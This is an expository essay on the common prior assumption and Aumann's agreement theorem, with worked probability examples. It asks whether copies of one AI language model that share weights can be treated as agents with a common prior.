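# The common prior assumption and whether AI instances sharing weights share beliefs

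## Beliefs, evidence and what it means for agents to share them

The common prior assumption, used in models in game theory and economics, is that rational agents start from the same probabilities and differ in opinion only because they have since observed different things. Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, one of the best-known results about rational disagreement, depends on it. In a related family of theorems, whether a group can act as a single rational decision-maker also depends on whether its members hold the same probabilities.

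Economists had people in mind when they studied shared beliefs, but copies of an AI model are another kind of group. A company that runs a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives) usually runs many copies at once, and may set several of them to work on one task. Theorists can treat a group as one rational agent only if its members' beliefs meet certain conditions. Copies of one model look like the best candidates because they have identical trained parameters.

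### Weights, contexts and instances

A model's weights are the numerical parameters set by training, and they are the same in every copy. The context is all the text a running copy conditions its output on: its instructions, the conversation so far, results from tools such as web search, and its own earlier reasoning. An instance is one running copy together with its context. Persistent memory consists of stored notes that the surrounding software adds to an instance's context in later sessions. These notes reach the model only as text and do not change its weights.

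Two instances of one model can therefore assign different probabilities only because their contexts differ. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) make this point in a footnote to *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, which proposes a betting scheme for combining the forecasts of several models. They note that with fixed weights, a model's output depends only on its input. (Random sampling can still produce different words from the same context, but the underlying probabilities are the same.) They treat copies of one base model, each with a different context for the same question, as agents with a common prior and different private information. They treat models that differ in architecture, training data or fine-tuning as agents with different beliefs, even when all of them read the same question. They stipulate this modelling choice without defending it. A fixed rule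 for turning contexts into probabilities need not update one prior in the way probability theory requires.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that 1,000 agents running on one model contributed about as much to a prediction market, where prices serve as forecasts, as 1.4 independent forecasters would have. Mixing different models on the same market mechanism substantially reduced the dependence between agents. Copies therefore forecast very much alike, but this only suggests that they share a prior, because agents with different priors who read the same news also tend to revise their forecasts in the same direction.

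"Belief" can have a minimal meaning here. An instance's belief that a build will fail is the probability of failure in its output, either stated by the instance or computed by a researcher from the scores the model gives to the possible answers. The mathematics requires no further assumptions about what happens inside the model.

### States, events and updating

A state is one complete description of how the relevant part of the world might be, and an event is a set of states. Suppose that instances A and B of one model work on the same software project, and that the open question is whether tonight's build (the process that turns source code into a working program) will fail. Each instance will read one log, and a log is either alarming or reassuring. An alarming log turns up three times in four when the build is going to fail, and one time in four when it is going to succeed. Both instances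 give the build a 0.30 chance of failing before they read anything. Two possible outcomes and two possible versions of each log make eight states:

| State | Build | A's log | B's log | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | alarming | alarming | 0.16875 |
| 2 | fails | alarming | reassuring | 0.05625 |
| 3 | fails | reassuring | alarming | 0.05625 |
| 4 | fails | reassuring | reassuring | 0.01875 |
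| 5 | succeeds | alarming | alarming | 0.04375 |
| 6 | succeeds | alarming | reassuring | 0.13125 |
| 7 | succeeds | reassuring | alarming | 0.13125 |
| 8 | succeeds | reassuring | reassuring | 0.39375 |

The event "the build fails" consists of states 1 to 4, whose probabilities add up to 0.30. Each probability in the table is a product, such as 0.30 × 0.75 × 0.75 for state 1. This assumes that the two logs are independent given the outcome, so someone who already knew whether the build would fail would learn nothing about one log from the other. If both logs recorded the same faulty test machine, the assumption would be false and the table would need different numbers.

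An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing a given body of evidence, shown here in the last column of the table. The likelihood of some evidence under a hypothesis is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. For example, an alarming log has likelihood 0.75 if the build will fail and 0.25 if it will not. The posterior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns after updating the prior on the evidence by Bayes' rule. To update, the agent sets the probability of every row that the evidence excludes to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this the Principle of Conditionalization.

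If A's log is alarming, A can rule out states 3, 4, 7 and 8. The four remaining states have a total probability of 0.40, and the two failing states among them account for 0.225, so A's probability of failure is 0.225/0.40 = 0.5625. If B's log is reassuring, B is left with states 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their total probability is 0.60, and the failing states among them account for 0.075, so B's probability of failure is 0.075/0.60 = 0.125. An instance with both logs in its context would be left with only states 2 and 6, and its probability of failure would be 0.05625/0.1875, which is 0.30 again.

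The same calculation is quicker in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. Yudkowsky, So8res and Church, in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, write that the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. A probability of 0.30 is odds of 3 to 7. A's log is three times as likely if the build will fail as if it will not, so A moves to 9 to 7, or 0.5625. B's log is a third as likely if the build will fail, so B moves to 1 to 7, or 0.125. With both logs, the factors of 3 and 1/3 cancel and the odds stay at 3 to 7.

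"Before" and "after" are relative to the evidence in question. Once A has read its own log, 0.5625 is its posterior with respect to that log and its prior with respect to B's. The arithmetic works the same way whichever moment is treated as the beginning. The choice matters little in this example, but it matters a good deal for language models, because their contexts usually contain a lot of text before anyone asks for a probability.

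### What an agent knows

Economists describe what an agent can observe with an information partition, which divides the possible states into cells. The agent knows which cell contains the actual state, but not which state in that cell is actual. A's partition puts states 1, 2, 5 and 6, in which its log is alarming, in one cell and the other four states in a second cell. B's partition puts states 1, 3, 5 and 7 in one cell and states 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the other. The partition describes everything relevant about what an agent observes, so there is no need to list every message the agent might receive.

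Representing an agent's information as a partition is a strong idealization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), such agents never know anything false, know what they know, and know what they do not know. The model as it stands cannot represent an instance that misreads a log or loses track of a line in a very long context.

### Beliefs and choices

Probabilities alone don't determine what an agent should do. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums up the theory in a slogan, "choose the act with the highest expected utility". An agent is an expected-utility maximizer if one probability function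 and one utility function are enough to describe its choices.

Suppose both instances must choose whether to ship the build or hold it back, and they have the same utility function. Shipping a working build has a utility of 10, shipping one that fails has a utility of −20, and holding has a utility of 0. If p is the probability of failure, the expected utility of shipping is 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, so shipping is better than holding when p is below one third. A should therefore hold, since its p is 0.5625, while B should ship, since its p is 0.125. The two agents have the same values and the same prior, yet they recommend opposite actions, each correctly given its own evidence, and no single probability function describes both choices. An instance with both logs would have a p of 0.30 and would narrowly favor shipping, which would have an expected utility of 1.

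Averaging the two opinions does not repair this, because it can lead to a different decision from combining the evidence behind them. The average of 0.5625 and 0.125 is about 0.34, just over the threshold, so it favours holding a build that the combined evidence favours shipping.

### Same prior, same posterior, common knowledge

When people say that two agents share beliefs, they can mean any of three things, and the build example keeps them apart.

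People who say that agents share beliefs may mean that the agents have the same prior, which is the sense the common prior assumption uses. A and B have the same prior because both work from the table above, and they still have it after different logs lead them to different probabilities. But whether agents share a prior depends on the starting point. Suppose B has a note in persistent memory that builds of this project often fail, and the note raises B's probability of failure from 0.30 to 0.50 before B opens the log. The reassuring log then lowers that probability to 0.25 instead of 0.125. If we start before the note, A and B may still have the same prior and different evidence, but it is equally accurate to say that just before the logs their priors are 0.30 and 0.50.

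They may also mean that the agents have the same posterior, that is, the same probabilities after each has seen its own evidence. A and B have different posteriors, 0.5625 and 0.125. If both logs had been alarming, both instances would have ended at 0.5625. Agents with different priors can also reach the same posterior. A model that started at about 0.79 and read a reassuring log would come down to 0.5625, the same as A.

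The most demanding reading is that the agents' posteriors are common knowledge among them, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Mutual knowledge requires only that everyone knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a class of students who each know that the instructor will be late, but who may each suppose that nobody else knows. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, and that they know that she knows. Roughly the same difference can arise between AI instances. If software sends a number to A and B separately, without telling either that the other has it, the number is only mutual knowledge. A transcript that both instances read, and that each can see the other reading, comes much closer to making the number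 common knowledge.

Agents can have equal posteriors without this being common knowledge, and some equal posteriors would change if they became common knowledge. In the case where both logs are alarming, both instances have a posterior of 0.5625. A doesn't know what B has read, so A's cell includes states in which B's log is reassuring and B's posterior is 0.125. B is equally uncertain about A. If A learned that B's posterior was 0.5625, it could infer that B's log was also alarming, and its odds would rise to 27 to 7, a probability of about 0.79. B would make the same update on learning A's posterior.

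Theorems about rational agreement and about groups differ in which of these senses they require, so a result that holds for agents who share beliefs in one sense can fail for agents who share them in another. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that if two agents have the same prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if they are based on quite different information. Aumann summarizes this as "people with the same priors cannot agree to disagree". A and B have the same prior and different posteriors, but they are not a counterexample, because neither knows the other's posterior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, knowing each other's posteriors would not be enough to guarantee agreement if neither agent knew that the other had this knowledge.

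The theorems that let a group act as one expected-utility maximizer roughly require its members to share probabilities when the group chooses. If A and B choose after reading their logs, the relevant probabilities are their posteriors, which differ. If they choose at the planning stage, before either log arrives, they can compare rules for acting on the logs using the same probabilities, those in the table. One such rule is to ship unless both logs are alarming. Before the logs arrive, A and B both give it an expected utility of 3.9375, compared with 1 for always shipping and 0 for always holding. After seeing an alarming log, A still prefers the rule, which now ships only if B's log is reassuring. By A's posterior, the rule's expected utility is about 0.47, compared with 0 for holding and −6.875 for shipping whatever B's log shows.

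## What the common prior assumption says

The build example gave both instances the same table of probabilities. Game theorists usually start instead with players' opinions about one another, and ask whether all of these opinions could come from a single table. The common prior assumption is that such a table exists. The assumption entered game theory in the late 1960s as part of the solution to a practical difficulty.

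### Beliefs about beliefs

Until 1967, game theory dealt almost entirely with players who know what everyone stands to gain. The economist Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two firms that compete on price when neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be. It also depends on what the first firm thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, because that belief affects the second firm's price. The first firm must then consider what the second firm thinks the first firm believes, and so on without end. Each level after the first is a probability distribution over the distributions one level below. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of games with incomplete information.

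He solved this by combining everything private about a player into one variable, the player's type. A firm's type determines its costs and resources, and also the probabilities it assigns to the other firm's possible types. Each of those types has its own probabilities, so a theorist can work out as many levels of belief as a problem requires. In the build example, an instance's type is the log it has read. If A's log is alarming, A assigns a probability of 0.53 to B's log being alarming too. A therefore thinks there is a 0.53 probability that B puts the chance of failure at 0.5625, and a 0.47 probability that B puts it at 0.125. The theorist can use the same table to work out what A thinks B thinks A believes, and every level after that.

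Describing players by their types does not guarantee that their beliefs could all come from a common source. Harsanyi therefore added a separate requirement, which he called consistency. One "basic probability distribution" must cover all the combinations of types, and each type's beliefs must follow from it by conditioning on that type. He pictured a lottery that draws a pair of firms from a population of possible pairs. Both firms know the odds, and each sees only its own type. A firm that does not know its rival's costs is then like a card player who cannot see the other hands, and game theorists already had methods for card games.

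Harsanyi allowed for games that do not meet this requirement. The game theorist Reinhard Selten had suggested to him a version that works even when no basic distribution exists, in which every possible type is a separate player. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, Harsanyi recommends a consistent model unless there are special reasons against one, and extends the theory to the inconsistent case.

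### The definition

A formal statement needs only states, information partitions and posteriors. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, gives one for a finite set of states. Write P_i(E | C) for the probability that agent i gives to event E when its information is the cell C of its partition. The common prior assumption holds if there is one probability distribution P over the states that gives every cell of every agent a probability above zero and satisfies

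P_i(E | C) = P(E and C) / P(C)

for every agent i, every cell C of that agent's partition and every event E. The right-hand side is Bayes' rule. The P there carries no subscript, and that is the whole content of the assumption. In the build example P is the last column of the table, and the formula gives the 0.5625 that A reached after an alarming log.

An agent considered alone can never violate the equation. Samet (1996) observes in *Common Priors and Markov Chains* that an agent's possible priors are exactly the weighted averages of its posteriors. For example, mixing A's posterior after an alarming log with its posterior after a reassuring one, in any proportions, gives a prior from which A could have reached both. Every agent with more than one cell therefore has many possible priors, and the assumption requires one distribution to be a possible prior for every agent. For simplicity,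 the statements below assume that the agents have no common knowledge about the actual state except that it is on the list. Samet shows that there is then at most one such distribution.

The clause about positive probability is needed because Bayes' rule does not constrain what an agent should believe after an event its prior gave zero probability. Without the clause, a distribution could count as an agent's prior even if it gave zero probability to the evidence the agent has seen. Lipman's definition requires the common prior to generate the agents' beliefs, not merely to be consistent with them.

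The equation does not involve time, and P need not be an opinion that anybody ever held. Drawing on a theorem by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, Lipman stresses that the agents' present beliefs, including all their beliefs about each other's beliefs, determine whether a common prior exists.

### The assumption and the Harsanyi doctrine

The common prior assumption is a property that a given model has or lacks, whereas the Harsanyi doctrine is a claim about rationality. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, describes the doctrine as the position that people are "created equal" in their probability assessments before they receive information, so that all later differences come from what they have learned. Economists often use the two names interchangeably, but a person can accept either without the other. Two forecasters who trained under one teacher may share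 a prior even if rationality permits different ones. An economist may also assume a common prior only to isolate the effects of information, without taking a view on whether rationality requires one.

The assumption follows from the doctrine only if the agents are rational and at some earlier point all had the same evidence. Hellman notes the objection that people never had the same evidence, since everyone receives different sensory data from birth. The assumption is still widely used. Hellman quotes Aumann's 1987 remark that common priors are explicit or implicit in the "vast majority" of the economic literature on agents with different information.

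### Beliefs that no single prior can produce

The assumption can fail while the agents' statements look perfectly compatible. Suppose A has read a test report and knows whether the tests passed (row 1) or failed (row 2). B has read a server monitor and knows whether the server is up (column 1) or down (column 2). Two rows and two columns make four states, and the agents have these beliefs:

| Agent and what it knows | Its beliefs about the rest |
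|---|---|
| A, in row 1 | column 1: 1/2, column 2: 1/2 |
| A, in row 2 | column 1: 1/2, column 2: 1/2 |
| B, in column 1 | row 1: 2/3, row 2: 1/3 |
| B, in column 2 | row 1: 1/2, row 2: 1/2 |

Let p11, p12, p21 and p22 be the probabilities that a common prior would give the four states, with the row written first. A's beliefs require p11 = p12 and p21 = p22. B's beliefs in column 2 require p12 = p22, so all four probabilities must be equal. But B's beliefs in column 1 require p11 to be twice p21, so no common prior can produce these beliefs.

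The failure can also be seen without algebra. A thinks the server is equally likely to be up whether the tests passed or failed, so A treats the two facts as unrelated. B thinks the tests are more likely to have passed if the server is up than if it is down, so B treats them as related. The two facts cannot be both related and unrelated under a single distribution, so A and B cannot have a common prior.

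Yet A and B never give conflicting numbers for the same open question, because A is uncertain only about the server and B only about the tests. They don't openly contradict each other like the agents in Lipman's example, where one is certain that a quantity is low and also certain that the other gives "low" a probability of zero. Aumann's theorem doesn't help find the problem either, because both agents' probabilities are common knowledge only for events that are certain or impossible. The closest candidate is the event that row and column match, meaning that the tests passed and the server is up, or the tests failed and the server is down. A gives this event 1/2 whatever the report said, but B gives it 2/3 in column 1 and 1/2 in column 2.

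A and B would have a common prior if B gave row 1 a probability of 2/3 in column 2, as in column 1. B, like A, would then regard the two facts as unrelated. The condition p12 = p22 would become p12 = 2 × p22, and the prior would be 1/3 for each state in row 1 and 1/6 for each state in row 2.

This is odd if the server is up, because B does not then hold the figure that changed. That figure still determines whether A and B have a common prior, because A does not know which column is the actual one and assigns probability 1/2 to B's holding the figure.

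### A test that needs no earlier stage

Oddities like this led several economists to ask whether the assumption means anything when no earlier stage existed. One of them, Faruk Gul, gave a four-state example with the same structure, in which one person knows whether it is raining. According to Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, the critics objected that every state except the actual one is a device for describing what the agents think. It is then hard to see what it would mean for the agents to have once assigned probabilities to these states.

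Bonanno and Nehring answer with a condition on present beliefs alone. In a finite model, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet that the agents commonly know to favor each of them. A bet is a list of payments between the agents, one for each state. It favors an agent if the agent's expected payment, calculated from its present posterior, is positive. Stephen Morris, Yossi Feinberg and Samet proved closely related results.

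Half of this follows from averaging. Suppose that P is a common prior and that a bet favors both A and B in every state, as it must if they have common knowledge that it does. The bet's value to A under P is the average of A's expected gains over its cells, weighted by each cell's probability under P. This value is positive because every number in the average is. The bet's value to B is positive for the same reason. But B's payments are A's payments with the sign reversed, so the two values add up to zero and cannot both be positive.

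The other half uses geometry. An agent's possible priors form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every mixture of its members. If A's set and B's set do not meet, then by a standard theorem a flat surface separates them. This surface corresponds to a list of payments, one for each state, and a threshold that the expected payment exceeds for every prior in A's set and falls below for every prior in B's. Subtracting the threshold from each payment makes the expected value positive in every one of A's cells and negative in every one of B's, so A gains by receiving these payments and B gains by making them.

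In the example with the tests and the server, the following bet does this:

| | Column 1: server up | Column 2: server down |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1: tests passed | A pays B 4 | B pays A 5 |
| Row 2: tests failed | B pays A 7 | A pays B 6 |

A expects to gain 0.5 in either row, since (−4 + 5)/2 and (7 − 6)/2 are both 0.5. B expects to gain 2/3 × 4 − 1/3 × 7 = 1/3 in column 1 and (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5 in column 2. So both expect to gain in every state, and each can work out that the other does too. B wins when the row and column match, so this is roughly a bet on the event they disagree about. If B instead gave row 1 a probability of 2/3 in column 2, it would expect 1/3 × 6 − 2/3 × 5 = −4/3 there, and would refuse the bet whenever the server was down.

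For two agents, Bonanno and Nehring show that the condition amounts to agreement on every aspect of their beliefs that is common knowledge, provided that these aspects include expected values of quantities as well as probabilities of events. In Gul's example, it is common knowledge that one person's expected value for a quantity is 0.11 and the other's is 0.12. With three or more agents, the agents' payments must sum to zero in each state. Bonanno and Nehring are less comfortable with this version because it no longer describes agreement on one thing, and they are unsure whether it makes sense without an earlier stage.

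Samet's second test uses estimates of estimates. For the event that row and column match, A's probability is 1/2 in both rows, so B's estimate of A's probability is 1/2, A's estimate of that estimate is 1/2, and so on. B's probability for the same event is 2/3 or 1/2, depending on the column. A gives each column probability 1/2, so A's estimate of B's probability is 7/12, and all later estimates in that sequence are also 7/12. Samet proves that such sequences always converge, and that a common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, all of its sequences converge to the same value. Here one converges to 1/2 and the other to 7/12, so A and B have no common prior.

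Hellman turned this test into a measure of how far two agents are from having a common prior. The limits of the two sequences pick out one prior for each agent, and the measure is the difference between those priors. For the matching event, the difference is 1/12. Hellman also shows that if two agents' expectations of some quantity are common knowledge, they differ by exactly as much as these two priors disagree about it. Agents whose priors are close can therefore disagree openly, but only by a little.

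### How much the assumption restricts beliefs

*Most games violate the common priors doctrine* (Nyarko 2010) shows that the common prior assumption excludes almost all the beliefs that players could have about each other's types. The beliefs that satisfy Harsanyi's consistency condition have measure zero, so if someone picked the players' beliefs at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of picking a consistent set would be zero.

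The reason is that a common prior has fewer free numbers than the beliefs do. In the two-by-two example, four numbers specify the beliefs: A's probability for column 1 in each row, and B's probability for row 1 in each column. A prior over the four states has only three free numbers, because its probabilities must add up to one. Common priors can therefore produce only a three-dimensional set of beliefs within a four-dimensional space. That set has no volume, just as a plane has none in three-dimensional space. Nyarko adds that the ratio of the first dimension to the second tends to zero as the number of players grows. With two types per player, it is 3 to 4 for two players, 7 to 18 for three, and about 1 to 10 for ten.

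This does not mean common priors are rare in practice, because agents don't draw their beliefs at random. Agents that update the same distribution always have beliefs consistent with a common prior.

*How common are common priors?* (Hellman and Samet 2012) proves that the count also depends on who can observe what. Suppose there are three states, A cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and B cannot tell state 2 from state 3. A's beliefs fix the ratio of the first two probabilities, and B's beliefs fix the ratio of the last two. Nothing else constrains the probabilities, so a common prior always exists if both agents give some chance to every state they cannot rule out. The grid is different because it contains a loop. Going from the first state to the last through A's row and then B's column makes the two states equally probable, but going through B's column and then A's row makes the last half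 as probable as the first. The paper shows that in finite models without such loops, every set of beliefs has a common prior. In models with loops, the sets of beliefs that have a common prior are so sparse that an arbitrarily small change can leave the agents without one.

Lipman's main theorem seems to imply the opposite. It concerns the levels of belief that Harsanyi wanted to avoid writing down, which are an agent's probabilities, its beliefs about the other agent's probabilities, and so on. Lipman shows that for any finite number of levels, some model with a common prior reproduces them exactly, provided only that the agents' priors rule out the same states.

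The construction turns a difference in priors into a difference in information. Suppose that an asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner gives the lower value a probability of 2/3 and a possible buyer gives it 1/3, neither has private evidence, and all of this is common knowledge. The owner expects the asset to be worth 4/3 and the buyer expects 5/3, so both would welcome a sale at 3/2, and they have no common prior. To match two levels of these beliefs, Lipman makes four copies of each state, L1 to L4 for the lower value and H1 to H4 for the higher, and gives all eight the same probability. The agents then receive this information:

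| Agent | Cells of its information partition |
|---|---|
| Owner | {L1, L2, H1}, {L3, L4, H2}, {H3, H4} |
| Buyer | {L1, H1, H2}, {L2, H3, H4}, {L3, L4} |

In state L1 the owner assigns probability 2/3 to the lower value, because two of the three states in its cell are L states, and the buyer assigns it 1/3. Each is certain of the other's probability. The imitation fails at the next level of beliefs. The owner cannot exclude L2, and in L2 the buyer would think it possible that the state is H3 or H4, where the owner would be certain of the higher value. So the owner is not certain that the buyer is certain of the owner's probability. Eight copies of each state would delay the mismatch by one level and sixteen would delay it by two, but no finite number of copies removes it.

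Nyarko's result and Lipman's are compatible because Nyarko fixes the list of states and Lipman does not. Nyarko, like Hellman and Samet, asks how many of the possible beliefs over a fixed list are consistent. Lipman adds more states for each further level of beliefs to be matched, and matches only the levels up to that one. Similarly, fractions with a denominator of ten are isolated points on the number line, but a fraction with a large enough denominator can match any number to as many decimal places as required, even though most numbers are not fractions.

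Lipman warns that two models can match on many levels of belief and still lead to different behavior. In the original story, the owner and the buyer have common knowledge that both gain from a sale. In the imitation, both know this and each knows that the other knows it, but only for a finite number of levels, and that difference can change what they do.

Someone could ask two agents for their probabilities, then for their estimates of each other's, and so on for any finite number of rounds. By the theorem, the answers alone could never prove that the agents lacked a common prior unless one agent ruled out something the other thought possible. A questioner who also knew what each agent could have observed would have a better chance of proving it, because that knowledge would exclude the extra copies on which Lipman's construction relies.

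## Aumann's agreement theorem

In Lipman's example, an owner and a buyer disagree about what an asset is worth, and their disagreement is common knowledge. Aumann's theorem shows that this cannot happen between agents with a common prior. The short proof also identifies the number the agents agree on, which can reflect almost none of what they have seen.

### The theorem

Take a finite list of states, an event E, and two agents, A and B, each with its own information partition. Their common prior P gives every state a probability above zero. The theorem is:

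If it is common knowledge in the actual state that A's posterior for E is x and B's is y, then x = y.

An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Infinitely many clauses are hard to use in a proof, so Aumann's definition replaces them with a set of states, M. An agent knows an event if every state in its cell belongs to the event. A knows that B knows the event if B's cell lies inside the event in every state that A cannot rule out. Each further clause can bring in more cells, and M contains all of them. M starts as A's cell in the actual state and grows by adding every cell of B's that overlaps it, then every cell of A's that overlaps the enlarged set, and so on until there is nothing left to add. An event is common knowledge in the actual state exactly when it contains M.

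Economists describe M as a cell of the finest common coarsening of the two partitions. The finest common coarsening is the most detailed partition in which every cell is both a union of A's cells and a union of B's cells.

In the build example, M is the entire table. If A's log is alarming, A's cell overlaps both of B's cells, which together cover all eight states. A's posterior is 0.5625 in four of the states and 0.125 in the other four, so the posterior is not common knowledge and the theorem does not apply.

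### The proof

The construction of M stops only when none of A's cells lies partly inside M and partly outside it. M therefore consists of whole cells of A's that do not overlap, labeled D1, D2, ..., Dk.

A's posterior is common knowledge, so it equals x in every state in M, and therefore in each of these cells. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(E and Dj) = x × P(Dj)

for every j from 1 to k. Adding up the k equations gives

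P(E and M) = x × P(M),

which means that x = P(E | M). In other words, P(E | M) is the average of A's posteriors over the cells that make up M, weighted by the probability of each cell, and an average of identical numbers is that same number.

M also consists of whole cells of B's. The same steps give y = P(E | M), so x = y.

The first equation uses common knowledge, which makes A's posterior x in every cell of M. If A's posterior were x in its actual cell and another value in some other cell of M, the average over M could differ from x. The proof uses the common prior only in the last line. Agents with different priors P_A and P_B would get x = P_A(E | M) and y = P_B(E | M), which need not be equal. Lipman's owner and buyer have no private evidence, so M contains every state and the two averages are their priors, 2/3 and 1/3. Most critics of the theorem have therefore objected to the common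 prior, which many economists do not accept as a requirement of rationality.

In *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Leifer and Duarte (2022) give the same proof for any number of agents. They also prove a version in which the agents describe their uncertainty with quantum states instead of probabilities. The averaging step still works there, and they conclude that the theorem follows directly from how agents condition on new information.

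The proof also shows that the agreed number is P(E | M), the probability that an outsider with the same prior would assign to E if they knew only what is common knowledge between A and B.

### Reaching agreement by talking

Two agents who have just read different evidence will rarely have common knowledge of each other's posteriors. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) examines whether they can reach it by telling each other their posteriors in turn. One of its example dialogues has nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. A's information partition is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}, and B's is {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}. The event E is {3, 4}, and the actual state is 1.

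A starts with a posterior of 1/3, because one of the three states in its cell belongs to E. B starts with 1/2, because two of the four states in its cell do. Before anyone speaks, each agent knows the other's posterior. A's cell 123 lies inside B's cell 1234, so A knows that B's posterior is 1/2. B cannot tell whether A has 123 or 456, but A's posterior would be 1/3 either way.

These posteriors are nevertheless not common knowledge. B cannot rule out state 4, where A's cell would be 456. A would then think the state might be 5 or 6, and in either of those states B's posterior would be 0. So B does not know that A knows B's posterior.

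When one agent announces a posterior, the other works out all the states in which it would have heard that announcement and discards the rest. Each agent can do this for every possible state, so an announcement may split cells that do not contain the actual one. The dialogue goes as follows:

| Announcement | States in which the speaker would announce it | Listener's cells afterwards |
|---|---|---|
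| A: 1/3 | 1 to 6 | B: 1234, 56, 78, 9 |
| B: 1/2 | 1 to 4 | A: 123, 4, 56, 789 |
| A: 1/3 | 1 to 3 | B: 123, 4, 56, 78, 9 |
| B: 1/3 | 1 to 3 | A: 123, 4, 56, 789 |

A announces 1/3 twice, and only the repetition changes B's mind. If the state had been 4, then B's 1/2 would have ruled out 5 and 6 for A, and A would have become certain of E. A has not become certain, so B can discard state 4. That leaves B with 123 and a posterior of 1/3. (A's opening announcement turns out to be unnecessary here. It rules out states 7, 8 and 9, which B's 1/2 would have ruled out anyway.)

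Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such a dialogue always ends in agreement if the agents have a common prior and finitely many cells. Every announcement either splits one of the listener's cells or gives the listener no new information. A finite set of states allows only finitely many splits, so eventually neither agent's announcement splits anything. From then on, A's posterior is constant on each of B's cells, as it always is on each of A's own. It is therefore constant on M, which makes it common knowledge. The same holds for B's posterior, so by the theorem the two are equal.

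Rational agents can reach agreement in ways that look irrational. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) constructed dialogues in which the agents repeat the same two conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* (2023), by the same authors, proves the much stronger result that any finite sequence of announcements could begin a dialogue between two perfectly rational agents with a common prior. The only condition is that when one agent announces 0 or 1, the other agrees at once and neither changes its mind afterwards.

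One stage of their construction, with the weights rescaled to whole numbers and the event renamed, produces agents who agree and then both change their minds. There are 80 equally likely states. A learns the row, B learns the column, and the table counts the states in which a build fails or succeeds:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 fail, 3 succeed | none | 24 succeed |
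| Row 2 | none | 3 fail | 9 succeed |
| Row 3 | 24 succeed | 8 fail | none |

Suppose the actual state is in row 1 and column 1. A gives failure a probability of 9/36, or 1/4, and announces it. A would announce 1/4 in the other two rows as well, so B learns nothing. B also gives failure 9/36 and announces 1/4. B would have announced 1 in column 2 and 0 in column 3, so A now knows that the state is in column 1. Only 12 states remain for A, and the build fails in 9 of them, so A announces 3/4. In row 3 A would have announced 0 instead, so B moves to 3/4 too. The first two announcements matched even though the agents had not finished updating.

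A transcript of probabilities is therefore weak evidence about a common prior, as are the answers to Lipman's questions about beliefs about beliefs. Two agents can have a common prior and still state different probabilities for ten rounds, or agree from the start without having one.

### Agreement without the combined evidence

Suppose that someone tosses two fair coins. A sees only one of them, B sees only the other, and the question is whether the coins match. Whether A sees heads or tails, B's coin is equally likely to be either, so A's posterior is 1/2. The same is true of B. Both posteriors are 1/2 in all four possible states, so they are common knowledge before anyone speaks. The agents agree, and neither learns anything if they announce their posteriors, however many times they do it. But if A told B how A's coin landed, B would know whether the coins match.

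In the proof, the agents' agreed number is P(E | M). In this example M contains all four states, so an outsider who had seen neither coin would also give 1/2. If the agents pooled their evidence, they would instead condition on the overlap between A's cell and B's cell. That overlap is a single state, so they would know whether the coins match.

Exchanging probabilities sometimes achieves as much as exchanging evidence. In the nine-state dialogue, A's and B's original cells overlap in states 1, 2 and 3, which gives the 1/3 they settle on. In the build example, B can tell from A's announcement of 0.5625 that A's log was alarming, so B moves to 0.30, the probability that an instance with both logs would assign. A also moves to 0.30 once B announces it.

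In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call cases like the two coins rare. They found that, with probability 1, the agents reach in one step the posterior they would have had from sharing their evidence. The two coins are an exception because the posteriors after heads and after tails are exactly equal. If each coin landed heads 51% of the time, A would announce 0.51 after heads and 0.49 after tails, so the number would reveal how the coin landed. A review of the paper makes the same point with slightly unfair dice, where only a player who rolls a six gives a match a probability of 17.0%.

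But this reassurance depends on the agents announcing exact probabilities. If the agents with the 51% coins rounded to the nearest tenth, both would say 0.5 whatever they had seen, and they would learn nothing from each other, as with the fair coins. An agent that reports a rounded probability instead of its evidence can therefore withhold information that would have settled the question.

### How many messages agreement takes

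A dialogue that is guaranteed to end could still take an impractically long time, especially if the agents have to share most of what they know. Aaronson initially expected this to be one reason why honest, rational people disagree, but his results in *The Complexity of Agreement* pointed against this explanation.

Suppose that A and B have a common prior and take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event. Aaronson proved that after at most 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under the common prior. The bound does not depend on the number of states, so it is the same whether each agent has seen ten bits of evidence or ten million. Agreement to within 1/4 with probability 3/4 takes at most 64 messages, and agreement to within 0.1 with probability 0.9 at most 1,000.

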